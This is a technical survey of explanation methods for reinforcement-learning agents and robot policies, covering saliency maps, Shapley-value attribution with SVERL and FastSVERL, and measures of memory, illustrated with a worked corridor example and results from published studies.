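| left doorway | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | reads the sign | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| penalty notice | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | reads the sign | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The panel's blur score is ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5, three times that of the doorway. In SARFA, the equal shift in the logits cancels out in the softmax, so Δp is 0 and the panel stays dark. Blurring the panel wouldn't change the behaviour of even an agent that samples its actions from the softmax probabilities. Comparing probabilities instead of logits would have removed this effect from the blur score, but Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps.

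The panel does affect the return that the agent predicts. In the terms of Beechey and colleagues, the blur score mixes an explanation of a prediction with an explanation of behaviour. SARFA better explains why the agent chose left.

Both methods give the penalty notice a small score, even though blurring it changes the action and it is therefore a cause of the left turn by the test of intervention. The scores are small because the decision was close and a small change was enough to alter it. Finding out whether a patch changed the action requires checking the action itself.

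Puri and colleagues tested their maps on 40 chess players, who each saw 15 puzzles. Players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map, 40.8% with maps that used Greydanus and colleagues' score, and 24.6% with maps based on the change in the chosen move's Q-value alone. So a map that highlights the wrong pieces can make players do worse than they would with no map. The result is weaker evidence that SARFA describes the program correctly, because a map of the pieces a strong human player would consider should help just as much, however the program chose its move.

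### From a bright region to an object in use

People usually want to conclude more from a map than that some pixels matter. They see a bright patch over an object and infer that the agent is using the object. Spelled out, the inference needs five premises:

1. Altering the region's pixels changes the network's output.
2. The change in output matters for the choice of action.
3. The network is responding to the loss of information, and would not respond in the same way to any odd-looking image.
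4. The information concerns the object itself, rather than its position on the screen, its colour or whatever surrounds it.
5. The agent uses the object for the purpose the observer has in mind, such as aiming at it.

A bright region in a blur map shows only that blurring that region changes the agent's output. The bonus panel meets this premise but not the next, that the change reflects missing information. Whether it does depends on what replaces the original pixels. Finding out whether the agent responds to the object itself requires moving the object and checking whether the bright region moves with it. A map of one frame doesn't show the object's purpose, which concerns behaviour over many steps.

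Blur maps can reveal a strong cue in a fixed place. Greydanus and colleagues created a test with a known answer by adding pixels to the top of each frame. For some agents, the pixels encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make. For others, they held random values. Both groups reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games, the maps clearly distinguished the groups, with the hint pixels bright for the agents that had learned to rely on them. This was an easy case, though, because the hint pixels had no other role in the game and never moved.

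Dark regions are also unreliable evidence of irrelevance. The ball in Pong can be dark because a recurrent agent can predict its path from earlier frames. If two regions carry the same information, blurring either one alone may not change the agent's output, which is another case of overdetermination. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA scores each feature separately and ignores such dependencies. They also point out that removing chess pieces can't show that an empty square mattered.

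### Atrey and colleagues' test

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used these maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 were based on reading brightness as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. Some were almost impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

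The results supported the three claims that researchers tested. Maps had suggested that an agent in Ms. Pacman was memorising positions, and it ignored an extra pellet placed next to its usual route. An agent in Space Invaders kept shooting from the left after researchers inverted the enemy formation, and failed to clear it. In Seaquest, visualisations suggested that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and in further games it died mainly from suffocation.

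Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can edit the game's state, for instance by moving a wall. The game draws the picture as usual, so the network receives a normal image of a different situation. They made gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by masking whole objects, and tested three hypotheses.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel appears bright on the map. Moving the wall sideways gave evidence against the popular interpretation that the agent aims at the tunnel. If it did, the bright patch should follow the tunnel, but the patch became fainter when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern either.

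In maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score is often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide its route. They changed the display by resetting it to zero now and then, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent collected less reward, by varying amounts, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score in the maps hardly changed. In the object maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27.

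The remaining hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar are highlighted when they come close because the agent has learned to avoid them. During normal play, the blur maps showed a weak negative correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, no consistent relation remained.

None of the three hypotheses held as stated. Only the tunnel hypothesis was already a popular claim, and Atrey and colleagues formed the other two by looking at the maps themselves. They conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring and forming hypotheses, but that an explanation requires an experiment.

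The review alone seems to support that conclusion, but the experiments are weaker evidence against the maps than they first appear. In Amidar, the map highlighted the score, and tampering with the score did hurt the agent, so the map had identified something that mattered, though not how or how much. In Breakout, Atrey and colleagues measured what the map highlighted after the wall moved, rather than where the agent sent the ball. If the map doesn't follow the tunnel, the agent may not aim at tunnels in general, or it may do so without the map showing it. They also trained their own agents, which had no memory, while those of Greydanus and colleagues were recurrent. The tests show that the inference is unsafe, but they don't establish what any of the earlier agents was doing.

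### Randomised weights and the choice of filler

Another check, which takes less computation, tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and makes a new map after each step. If the map stays much the same, it can't be describing the trained agent. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applies this check to five methods, using 1,000 states from each of four games.

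Most of the methods passed the randomisation test. The blur method did worse because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, though that layer has the most direct effect on the action. Replacing the blur with black patches made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. Huber and colleagues think the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs. Puri and colleagues had made much the same criticism, based on chess positions.

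Passing this check only rules out the worst methods. To test faithfulness, Huber and colleagues started from a completely hidden image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the value of the state and so reflects the choice between actions. They also used two fillers for the hidden pixels, black and random noise. These are the average results for Pac-Man, where higher is better:

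| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With black filler, SARFA did best on the advantage and black patches did best on the Q-value, as the bonus panel suggests. The in-game score is a real example of such a panel, and every method except SARFA regularly highlighted it. With noise as the filler, the same two methods did worse than a random map. Both had used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched them to grey patches and noise, their results improved on the noise test and got much worse on the black one. A map may therefore describe how an agent reacts to one kind of damage to its image, chosen by the researcher.

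### Game agents since 2025

More recent work on games tries to answer Atrey and colleagues by measuring maps instead of judging them by eye. Beylier and colleagues add up the map's brightness over all the pixels belonging to an object and average the total over 50 images. They use the same images throughout training, so any change in the result must come from the network's weights. Their main maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of each layer, working backwards and keeping the total constant. They check the key results with gradient and perturbation maps, in case the pattern is a product of one method.

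Beylier and colleagues applied this method to agents trained with four algorithms on Atari games, to a version of Pong with altered rewards, and to simulated bodies that use both vision and a sense of their own posture. The profiles differed between algorithms and helped to reveal unintended strategies and overfitting to redundant senses. In Breakout, they also recoloured parts of the screen to test whether the profiles correlated with robustness. This is a clear improvement on interpreting single frames by eye, which is still done. For example, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares maps for the platform game CoinRun this way. But a link between profiles and behaviour across algorithms is still a correlation, since the algorithms differ in many other ways. Beylier and colleagues say that a profile alone can't establish that the policy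 uses a feature.

The deeper difficulty is that nobody has a known correct explanation of a trained network against which to check these methods. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) aims to provide a system where the correct explanation is known, by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. Its two versions exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator on all 64 games they support. Because every step of the machine is known, a researcher can compare an attribution, such as one from the joystick to a pixel, with the real mechanism. So far, the paper has shown that this is feasible with a few qualitative examples. A method that explains the console correctly might still fail on a trained network.

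### Robot policies that take images and language

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Many learn largely from demonstrations rather than reward, but the same questions arise about what they respond to. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) describes their input as a list of vectors, first for patches of the image and then for pieces of the instruction. In a transformer, adjustable weights, known as attention, determine how much each position in the list draws on the others. Researchers can display these weights as a map without perturbing anything.

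*VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that in two such models, OpenVLA and π0.5, the image patches that receive high attention consistently overlap with the robot and the objects it handles. In the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", attention moves from the stove to the pot. The overlap is greater for the robot and object together than for the object alone. *VLA-Trace* interprets this as a sign that the models rely on the whole area of interaction, but the difference may be partly due to size, since a larger region can overlap more with almost any map.

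Attention weights record where a network draws information from, but that information may have little effect on the agent's movement. Some studies use the maps with suitable caution. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) compares maps on two scenes and says only that better-placed attention may have contributed to its policies' gains. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) offers saliency maps as qualitative support for its measured results. Neither paper tests whether the highlighted regions produced the improvement.

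Other studies intervene in the model's computation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines policies that follow a visual cue instead of the instruction. It blocks attention from the action positions to one source at a time, such as the image or the instruction, and measures whether the internal representation of the action moves towards the cue or away from it. Image information moves the representation towards the cue in the early layers, and the instruction can move it back in later layers. Among the models tested, this correction worked best in SmolVLA, and it was weak or even went the wrong way in the models most prone to following the cue. An attention map showing that a policy draws on the instruction would not have revealed this difference.

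Activation patching swaps internal activity between runs to measure its effect on the action, which takes a lot of computation in large models. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the effect without carrying out each swap. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares these estimates with the real effects. The estimates were close in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, where they were worst in the early layers. A gradient method that works on one robot policy therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

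*ActGaze* (2026) builds the map into the policy. An extra output learns from interventions on the image to predict how relevant each patch is, and these predictions guide the robot in tasks that need high precision. The relevance scores add up to 1 across all patches and cameras, so they show only each patch's share. Some patch will always be bright, even when the image as a whole hardly mattered.

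Each of these maps covers one decision, or one short series of movements computed at once. But when a robot acts on an altered image, it moves differently, and its camera then records different images. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should let the robot continue after each alteration and judge how much the input matters by whether the robot still completes the task. It divides a successful run into phases and tests each type of input in each phase, since an instruction may matter while the robot is choosing an object but not once the gripper has closed on it.

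## Dividing the credit for an action among the things the agent knows

Hiding one part of the input at a time can miss overdetermined causes, such as two features that carry the same information. The Shapley value, which gave each of the three parties in the parliament example a third of the credit, avoids this by considering every combination of features.

### The formula and the corridor

The players are now features of the agent's situation, such as its place in the corridor and the side it remembers from the lamp. A characteristic function v(C) gives the quantity to explain, for instance the probability of an action, when only the features in the coalition C are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

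φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ], summed over all coalitions C that lack i

The last bracket is the change feature i makes when it joins C. The factor before the bracket is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i when the features are revealed in random order. Feature i's share is therefore the average change it makes over all possible orders.

A trained policy gives an action probability only when every feature is known, so v needs a separate definition for coalitions that leave some features out. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, average the agent's action probabilities over all the states it visits that match the known features, giving more weight to states it visits more often. They call their framework SVERL.

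In the corridor, suppose that reading the sign carries a penalty of 0.3 and the lamp has shown left, so the agent turns left at the junction with probability 1. One step in five is a junction, and the lamp shows left on half of all walks. These are the probabilities of turning left:

- with nothing known, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- with only the lamp's side known, 0.2
- with only the place known to be the junction, 0.5
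- with both known, 1

Revealing the junction raises the probability by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.8 if it comes after the lamp, so its share is the average, 0.6. The remembered lamp adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after the junction, so its share is 0.3.

### What the axioms guarantee

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four axioms. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues restate these for an agent's action probabilities:

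- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the probability with everything known and the probability with nothing known. In the corridor, 0.6 + 0.3 = 1 − 0.1.
- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if they make the same difference to every coalition.
- Linearity: if an agent chooses between two policies at random at each step, a feature's share is the average of its shares under the two, weighted by how often the agent uses each.
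- Nullity: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets a share of zero.

The axioms constrain how to divide the credit, but not how to choose v. If half of all steps were junctions, the four probabilities would be 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and each feature would receive 0.375. In a very long corridor, the junction's share would approach 0.75 and the lamp's 0.25. The agent does the same thing for the same reasons in all these cases. The shares differ only because finding out that the agent is at a junction is more informative when junctions are rare.

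The background also makes it impossible to rank features by their average share in an action's probability. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average, taken over all the states the agent visits, is always zero, because the shares measure departures from the agent's usual behaviour, which cancel out.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL uses a separate characteristic function for each of its three targets. The one above is for behaviour. For outcomes, v(C) is the return the agent would get if it acted on only the known features in the present state, using the averaged probabilities to choose its action, and followed its full policy in every other state. For predictions, the agent's actions do not change, and v(C) is the average value estimate over the visited states that match the known features.

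All three can be computed for the left turn in the corridor. The agent cannot walk on at the junction, so the outcome function leaves out that action and rescales the probabilities of the others.

| Known features | Probability of turning left | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| lamp | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| junction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
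| **Junction's share** | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lamp's share** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The junction gets most of the credit for the turn but none for the return, because knowing that it is at the junction does not help the agent choose the correct side. Neither feature gets any credit for the prediction, because the agent expects a return of 0.8 at every step of every walk.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the same disagreement with a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles. The vehicle turns right, although turning left would lead to the goal by an equally short route. At the next junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn would end the journey. Each turn subtracts 1 from the return and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

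At the first junction, knowing either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction and raise the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The two features split this increase equally, so each has a share of 0.25. Each has a share of 0 in the outcome, because turning either way gives a return of 8. With neither feature known, the predicted return is 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Knowing either one lowers it to 8, so each has a share of −0.25 in the prediction.

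Shares in the outcome can also be negative. In one small grid world, the agent starts in one of two squares in the same row. The best action is to go east from the first starting square and north from every other square. In the second starting square, knowing only the row makes the agent more likely to go east, because the first square is in the same row. This lowers its return from 6.83 to 6.5, while knowing both coordinates raises it to 7. The row's share is about −0.17 and the column's is 0.33.

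### What earlier studies had explained

Many earlier studies applied SHAP, a widely used software package for approximating Shapley values, directly to an agent's value function or policy. Beechey and colleagues argued in 2023 that the shares of credit calculated for a value function are unrelated to the agent's performance or behaviour. The calculation measures how hiding a feature changes the value estimate, but not how the agent would act without that feature.

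The clearest example is a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, in which the agent must block a line of two or lose. If the agent plays correctly, every game ends in a draw, so its value estimate is always zero and no square gets a share of it. But the outcome shares give the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which determine where the agent must block.

Shares in the policy concern behaviour, but they can mislead someone who wants to know which information the agent needs to do well. In another grid world, the horizontal position contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, yet the two contribute equally to the return. Knowing only the horizontal position also makes the worst action more likely. Some studies had a more basic problem because they averaged the numbers that label separate actions. If "left" is action 1 and "right" is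 action 3, their average is action 2, which may be "brake".

The criticism is right about how people interpreted the results, but "no relation" is too strong a description of the calculation itself. Shares in a value function are a legitimate way to explain what raises or lowers the estimate, and the 2025 framework includes them as explanations of predictions, but it is a mistake to present them as reasons for an action.

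### A masked feature is not the same as ignorance

When only the junction is known, v is 0.5 because the calculation averages over walks on which the agent remembers "left" and walks on which it remembers "right". On each walk, the agent is 80% sure of a side and turns that way. An agent that had seen no lamp would read the sign instead of turning, so its probability of turning left would be 0.

The choice between these two versions can reverse the ranking. If hiding the lamp means emptying the agent's memory, the four probabilities become 0 with nothing known, 0.2 with the lamp, 0 with the junction and 1 with both. The junction's share is then 0.4 and the lamp's is 0.6. The choice also changes the return at the junction without the lamp, where the averaged agent gets 0.5 and an agent that reads the sign because it knows nothing gets 0.7. Remembering the lamp therefore adds 0.3 to the return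 there by the first measure, but only 0.1 by the second.

Beechey and colleagues consider two ways of representing real ignorance of a feature. The first trains a new agent for each set of features, but such an agent solves a different problem and may not resemble the original. The second replaces the hidden feature with a special "unknown" value, but an agent that never saw this value in training has not learned to treat it as missing information. Beechey and colleagues also prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, the averaged policy is closest to the original in mean squared error.

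These are good reasons for using the average when nothing better is available. With the average, though, a share measures how much a feature helps to reproduce the agent's usual choice, not how the agent would cope without that feature. For the corridor agent, an empty memory is a meaningful state, so a researcher who wants to know what happens when the agent forgets should use an empty memory instead of the average.

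### Approximating the shares with FastSVERL

With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and each one requires an average over the agent's states. The corridor needs only four coalitions, but 36 features give about 69 billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the shares instead. Their method, FastSVERL, works as follows for behaviour:

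1. A characteristic network receives states in which random features have been replaced with a value that never occurs. It learns to predict the action probability that the agent's policy gives for the full state. Different states look identical once some features are hidden, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average over those states, which is v(C).
2. A Shapley network learns to output a share for each feature. For any coalition, the shares of its members should add up to v(C) − v(none) as closely as possible. Training samples very small and very large coalitions more often than middle-sized ones, to match the weights in the Shapley formula.
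3. The program adds the same correction to every share, so that their total satisfies the efficiency axiom.

The corridor example shows why this works. The junction alone raises the probability by 0.4 and the lamp alone raises it by 0.1, for a total of 0.5. Their credits must add up to 0.9, so each gets half of the missing 0.4. This gives 0.6 for the junction and 0.3 for the lamp, which are the exact Shapley values.

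Explaining outcomes requires a further network, trained by reinforcement learning, to estimate the return for each combination of state and coalition. After training, a decision can be explained with a single pass through the Shapley network.

Beechey and Şimşek tested accuracy on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour function, the outcome function and the outcome shares. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so shares learned from approximate functions were less accurate than shares learned from exact ones. For shares in a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 would be larger than it sounds, because it corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, a third of the lamp's share in the corridor.

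They measured speed in training updates and did not record the computing resources used. In a grid world with a variable number of dimensions, the updates needed for a fixed accuracy grew roughly polynomially with the number of states and hardly at all with the number of features. In three larger versions of Mastermind, the amount of training for behaviour also stayed about the same:

| Features | States, at least | Updates, characteristic network | Updates, Shapley network |
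|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

Nobody can check the accuracy of these larger models, because the exact values are infeasible to compute. When the networks stop improving, this shows only that training has converged, not that their estimates are accurate. For outcomes, the Shapley network's final training loss rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. This may be because the features interact more in the larger game or because the network learned less well.

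As a plausibility check, Beechey and Şimşek examined one decision in the largest version of Mastermind. Most of the credit went to the recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, and almost none went to the unused rows. Beechey and Şimşek suggest that the approximation respects nullity. This is weak evidence, because an empty row can be informative. In the exact calculation for a small version of the game, the empty bottom row got large shares of the credit for the first guess, since it shows that the game has just begun.

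A variant of the method leaves out the characteristic network. Each estimate of v(C) is instead the action probability in one random state that matches the known features. These estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training and was as accurate as using exact values of v. It requires a way to draw matching states, which is easy with 53 states and much harder with billions.

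FastSVERL can also update its explanations while an agent is still learning. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates for each update of the agent, their error rose sharply as the agent improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

### Impossible combinations and correlated features

SVERL uses a conditional average, which includes only states that match the known features. The common alternative, a marginal average, keeps the known features and fills in the others from randomly chosen states. In Mastermind, this can produce a board with clues for a guess that nobody made. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

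The conditional version has its own problem, which is that it gives credit to features the policy does not use. Suppose the corridor agent stores a second copy of the lamp's side that its output layer ignores. Knowing the copy is as informative as knowing the original, so the two split the credit:

| Method | Junction | Memory | Unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.667 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
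| Marginal | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Conditional, memory always before copy | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0 |

Beechey and colleagues reply that a trained network usually uses every input to some degree, so unused features are rare. This is probably true of most networks, but a feature with a tiny effect on the policy could still get a large share of the credit because it correlates with one that matters.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the marginal version, which it calls interventional, describes what happens to the output when somebody sets a feature, and suits debugging. The conditional version describes what we can infer about the output from observing the feature. *Null importance* (2026) similarly says that the meaning of a zero share depends entirely on the choice of v. An engineer who wants to change the corridor agent's behaviour needs the marginal result, because altering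 the copy would have no effect. Somebody predicting the agent's actions from outside could use the copy just as well as the original.

Other methods add information about which features cause which. Some average only over orders in which a cause is revealed before its effects, as in the last row of the table. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes several methods of this kind, which need a known causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead estimates the graph from data, uses it to avoid impossible combinations, and weights each feature by its estimated effect on the output. Both approaches give the unused copy less credit only if the graph is right, and learning a graph from an agent's records has the difficulties described for CausalXRL.

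*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a more general objection, arguing that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, that is, when one is close to a linear function of others. Equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so the ranking can flip from one model to the next. In the paper's simulations, the SHAP package's interventional mode did not help when the two features had equal effects. This instability matters more for claims about what a task requires than for explaining one particular agent, because two agents that rely on different features do differ, and their explanations should too.

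### Whether a fair share is a cause

At the junction, changing either feature alone would stop the agent turning left. If its memory held "right", it would turn right, and if it were still in the corridor, it would walk on. Both features are therefore causes with a responsibility of 1, but one gets twice as much credit as the other because junctions are rare.

A feature can also get a share of the credit for something it did not cause. At the third step, in the dark, the agent's probability of turning left is 0 whichever side it remembers. The four values are now 0.1 with nothing known, 0.2 with the lamp, 0 with the place and 0 with both. The remembered lamp gets a share of 0.05 and the place gets −0.15. The lamp's share is positive because remembering "left" would make a left turn more likely if the place were unknown.

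*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents this kind of result as a flaw in Shapley values themselves, not in their approximations. In this line of work, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. In the dark, the place alone guarantees that the agent won't turn left, so the lamp is irrelevant. The paper shows that irrelevant features can get non-zero shares and relevant ones can get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, however many inputs there are. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to coalitions that it argues should not count.

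The proofs are a serious problem for treating a share as evidence of relevance in this sense. The shares can still be correct as averages over coalitions, since remembering "left" does raise the expected probability of a left turn when the place is unknown. The disagreement is over whether such a coalition is relevant to an agent that knows where it is. It isn't relevant to the question of what would have changed this action. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly argues, on broader grounds, that the game being solved doesn't match the purposes people use the results for. It advises against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

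*CAS* (2026) distinguishes the effect of an intervention from what SHAP explains, which is the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. A feature may predict an output well as a proxy even if no one could affect the output by changing it. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that their shares do not reveal causal mechanisms and that any explanation built on them needs its own test.

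They give an example of how easily such stories arise. In the 2023 paper, they wrote that a simulated taxi's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal position when it was about to collect a passenger, because knowing the vertical position stops the taxi from attempting a pick-up in the wrong place. They later found that they had accidentally swapped the two positions' shares of the credit. They say their reasoning was not entirely wrong, but that they had considered only some of the coalitions.

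A cause that never varies in the agent's experience gets no share of the credit. With a penalty of 0.1, the corridor agent reads the sign because of the reliability it assumes for the lamp, but this reliability is the same at every step of every walk. Hiding it and averaging over the agent's experience changes nothing, so its share is zero and all the credit for reading the sign goes to the junction.

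## Memory: how much an action depends on the past

A Shapley value can measure the remembered side's contribution to an action only if a researcher has already identified that side as a feature. A trained recurrent network has no such labelled feature, so researchers have to use the whole recurrent state to measure how much a turn at the junction depends on the past.

### What counts as memory

Memory here means the information an agent keeps from earlier steps of its current task and can use when it acts. Cherepanov and colleagues describe it similarly, as recalling information from the past within one environment and one episode. They distinguish this from the transfer of skills between episodes or tasks, which they call procedural memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses "memory" only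 for the recurrent state.

Past experience can also affect an agent in other ways. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if somebody deleted the experience just before the turn:

| Where the experience is | Example in the corridor | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | the side the lamp showed on this walk | may change the turn |
| Training data | the walks from which the agent learned | none, because the weights already reflect them |
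| Replay buffer | past walks that the training program samples again to update the weights | none, unless training continues |
| Table of episodes | records of earlier walks that the agent looks up as it acts | may change the turn |

Cherepanov and colleagues also separate short-term memory, for events within the agent's context, from long-term memory, for events outside it. A test of long-term memory needs a context shorter than the shortest delay between an event and the decision that depends on it. A transformer that still has the lamp in its context at the junction can follow it without long-term memory.

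### Attribution to training data

Some methods trace an agent's decisions to the experience it learned from. They can help explain why an agent follows lamps at all, but not why it turned left on this walk and right on the last, since its training was the same for both.

*TREX* (2026) describes the basic method as training new policies with particular trajectories removed from the data and attributing any change in behaviour to their removal. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, examines a version that groups similar trajectories into clusters and attributes each decision to a cluster.

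Attribution is harder when an agent collects its own data during training, because removing one record changes the policy, which then collects different data. *RL-IF* (2026) therefore defines a record's influence over several rounds of training and splits it into effects on optimisation and on sampling.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested methods for attributing a behaviour to particular training steps by planting a behaviour with a known cause in a language model. Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. This matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. A high attribution score may therefore mean only that a training step changed the network a lot.

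### Four measurements of memory

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies memory within the task. POPGym Arcade is a set of ten simple video games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version. In the fully observable version of Battleship, the agent sees the result of every shot it has fired. In the partially observable version, it sees only the result on the square under its cursor, so it has to remember the rest. Both versions have the same rules and rewards.

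Two of their measurements compare average returns, J:

Observability gap = J(with memory, fully observable) − J(with memory, partially observable)

Memory bias = J(with memory, fully observable) − J(without memory, fully observable)

The gap is the return an agent loses by having to infer what it can't see. The bias covers all other effects of adding a memory to the network, such as making it larger or harder to train.

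In a fully observable version of the corridor, the lamp's signal would stay visible until the junction. The side of the prize would stay hidden, because an agent could not work it out from remembering the lamp, and the best possible return has to be the same in both versions. Suppose reading the sign carries a penalty of 0.3 and a network without memory gets the best return, 0.8, in the fully observable version. A network with memory is harder to train and gets 0.75 there and 0.65 in the dark corridor. Its bias is −0.05 (0.75 − 0.8) and its gap is 0.10 (0.75 − 0.65).

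A gap of zero doesn't show that an agent remembers anything. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that forgets the lamp reads the sign and gets 0.9, which is the best possible return in either version.

The other two measurements use gradients. To find out how an earlier frame oₜ affects the Q-values at a later step n, the program backpropagates through the policy and the memory:

G(t) = Σ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂oₜ‖², summed over all actions a

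Displayed pixel by pixel, this gives a saliency map for each past frame. A few maps might be unrepresentative, so Wang and colleagues also compute a recall density, which is each frame's share of the total gradient:

δ(t) = g(t) ÷ Σ g(i), summed over all frames i up to n

Here g(t) is the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels of frame t and all actions. Episodes differ in length, so the program expresses each frame's position as a fraction of the episode and averages the densities across episodes at each fraction. For agents that learn a policy directly, the program uses gradients of the action probabilities instead.

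### Two networks with the same return

Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory network on every game, using five random seeds for each. The networks included a transformer and several recurrent designs, among them GRU, MinGRU, LRU and Gated DeltaNet (GDN). An extra connection let the policy bypass the memory when it wasn't useful.

GDN and MinGRU had almost the same average return on the partially observable games (0.469 and 0.471), but GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias was 0.091 more negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that GDN recovers the hidden state better but has stronger disadvantages of other kinds.

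These two differences are really one finding. It follows from the definitions that

J(with memory, partially observable) = J(without memory, fully observable) + bias − gap

The return without memory is the same in both calculations. If two networks also have the same partially observable return, any difference in bias must come with an equal difference in gap. So the only new fact is that GDN scored about 0.09 lower on the fully observable games. GDN may be better at inferring what it can't observe, or it may have learned some games so badly that it had little return to lose when information was hidden.

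The unscaled returns contain examples of both:

| Game | GDN, full | GDN, partial | MinGRU, full | MinGRU, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, hard | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Skittles, easy | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Navigator, medium | −0.42 | −0.29 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

In pole balancing, GDN's smaller gap reflects better play with missing information. Its gap is also smaller in Skittles and Navigator, but MinGRU scores higher in both versions of each game. GDN's gap in Navigator is negative, so it can't come from a loss of information.

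The average bias was negative for every memory network, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a penalty for having a memory. A single game can account for much of that negative average. On fully observable Tetris, the network without memory scored between −0.57 and −0.21, while LRU scored about −0.98. Averaged over the other nine games, LRU had a slightly higher unscaled return than the network without memory, at 0.66 against 0.63.

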